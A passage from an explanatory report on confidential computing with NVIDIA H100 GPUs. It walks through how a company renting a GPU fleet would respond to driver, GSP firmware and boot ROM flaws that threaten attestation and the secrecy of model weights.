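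Ordinary driver bugs are more common than firmware or boot ROM flaws and often have higher severity scores. In May 2026 NVIDIA fixed 14 of them, the worst rated 8.8, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. In that bug, the driver reuses memory it has already freed. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists Linux drivers before 595.71.05 among those affected. In GPU-CC the driver runs inside the CVM, so the main danger comes from a malicious program already running there. A new CVM image can fix the bug without changing the GPU's flash.

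Getting advice may take longer than installing the fix. In the forum thread *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, someone who ran GPU servers on a financial company's isolated network asked whether they had to patch. They had no NVIDIA support licence, and Dell, which made the servers, had referred them to NVIDIA. A customer should find out in advance whom its provider would call for advice and whether the provider can download GPU firmware.

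### A flawed GSP image on 1,000 GPUs

Suppose a company rents 1,000 H100s in 125 servers and builds its own CVM image. At 09:00 on a Monday, NVIDIA announces that GSP-RM in driver A has a flaw that lets the host read protected GPU memory. Driver B fixes it. The signature on the flawed GSP-RM is genuine, and driver A still passes attestation.

The times below are assumptions, but the order would suit most fleets:

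1. **09:30.** The company sets driver B as the minimum on its key server. No GPU with driver A can get a key from then on.
2. **09:30 to 10:30.** It overwrites the weights in GPU memory and shuts down every CVM that uses driver A.
3. **10:30 to 14:30.** It builds an image with driver B and tests it on one server, including attestation and a real job.
4. **14:30.** It adds the new image's hash to the key server's list and removes the old one.
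5. **14:30 to 15:45.** It resets the GPUs and starts the new CVMs, 25 servers at a time. Each of the five batches takes 15 minutes.
6. **Afterwards.** It replaces passwords and other secrets that the old jobs used, and asks NVIDIA whether it will revoke driver A's RIM and block the old GSP files with fuses.

The key server comes first because installing driver B doesn't stop a dishonest host from keeping a few GPUs on driver A and waiting for work. Those GPUs are harmless to the company once they can't get the key.

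Old reports stop being acceptable at 09:30, whatever time the GPU signed them. This matters if the company saves the tokens that NVIDIA's remote service issues. A token from 09:10 still has a valid signature and records a successful result, so the key server has to check the driver version in the token each time it releases a key, instead of relying on that result.

The period of exposure is harder to shorten. If the attacker could first use the flaw at time *t_a* and the last job on driver A stops at *t_s*, the exposure is:

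*E* = *t_s* − *t_a*

The company controls only *t_s*. It stops its jobs 90 minutes after the announcement, but if it had used driver A for 90 days and the attacker knew about the flaw all along, the exposure is 90 days and 90 minutes. A new encryption key won't recover weights that were copied in that time. The saved reports would not show whether anyone copied them, so the company has to decide whether to treat them as stolen.

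Stopping early leaves each GPU idle for an average of 4.75 hours, or 4,750 GPU-hours in total. If the company let the old jobs run until their replacements were ready, it would lose only 15 minutes per GPU, or 250 GPU-hours, but the last job would be exposed for another 5 hours. Waiting might be reasonable for a public model, but the company should stop at once if secret weights are on an untrusted host.

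This plan works only if an attacker can't use driver A to sign a report that names driver B. It's unclear whether a new GSP-RM gives the GPU a new attestation key. If it doesn't, an attacker who extracted the key through the flaw could sign false reports that satisfy the new minimum.

The company can check this on its test server by comparing the public key in one GPU's attestation certificate under both drivers. If the key changes, the key server can reject the old key. If the key stays the same, the company should ask NVIDIA whether the flaw could have exposed it, and hold back its weights until it gets an answer. NVIDIA could repair such a leak by changing a part of the firmware that does affect the key.

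The response to a flaw in the FSP's firmware would follow the same order, except that the provider would have to install the fix. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* (July 2026) lists an update time of 11 minutes and 11 seconds per GPU tray. Updating the whole fleet would take about 56 minutes, plus resets, at 25 servers at a time, or more than 23 hours at one server at a time.

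Servers with old firmware take longer to update. Supermicro, a server maker, tells owners of H100s with firmware older than 1.1.2 to install that version before anything newer, and to request it from technical support. The operator has to stop all work on the GPUs first, because activity can block the update. Afterwards the customer should confirm the update with a new attestation report because, according to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, the BMC can occasionally list the wrong firmware versions while a server starts.

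### When the secret in the fuses leaks

A boot ROM flaw could leave the company with far fewer ways to respond. The Tegra X1's ROM flaw gave attackers access to secrets in the chip's fuses. If a similar flaw exposed an H100's device identity key, an attacker could sign false reports that meet every minimum the company set, and no update would prevent this.

If one GPU's key leaks, NVIDIA can revoke that GPU's certificate, and the other 999 in the fleet can keep working. But a ROM flaw would be in every H100, and any owner could secretly extract the key from their own card, so NVIDIA wouldn't know which certificates to revoke. It could instead revoke the model certificate, which sits above the device certificates in the chain, but every H100 that depends on it would fail attestation, including the whole fleet.

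Some partial defences might remain. If the flaw were in the code that reads the FSP's firmware from flash, an updated external root of trust could reject malicious files before the FSP saw them. This would help only on boards that have the chip, and it would not stop attackers using keys they had already extracted. A list of approved GPUs would block keys stolen from other people's cards, but not a key the provider had taken from one of the 1,000.

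A company that owns its servers and has guarded them since delivery might reasonably keep using them while it waits for replacements. A company that rents from a provider it doesn't trust can't rule out tampering and should remove its weights from the servers. It would then need GPUs with a corrected boot ROM and new identity keys, and getting enough of them could take months. Its rental contract should therefore let it leave if NVIDIA revokes the GPUs' certificates, and it should know beforehand which of its models could run on other hardware.
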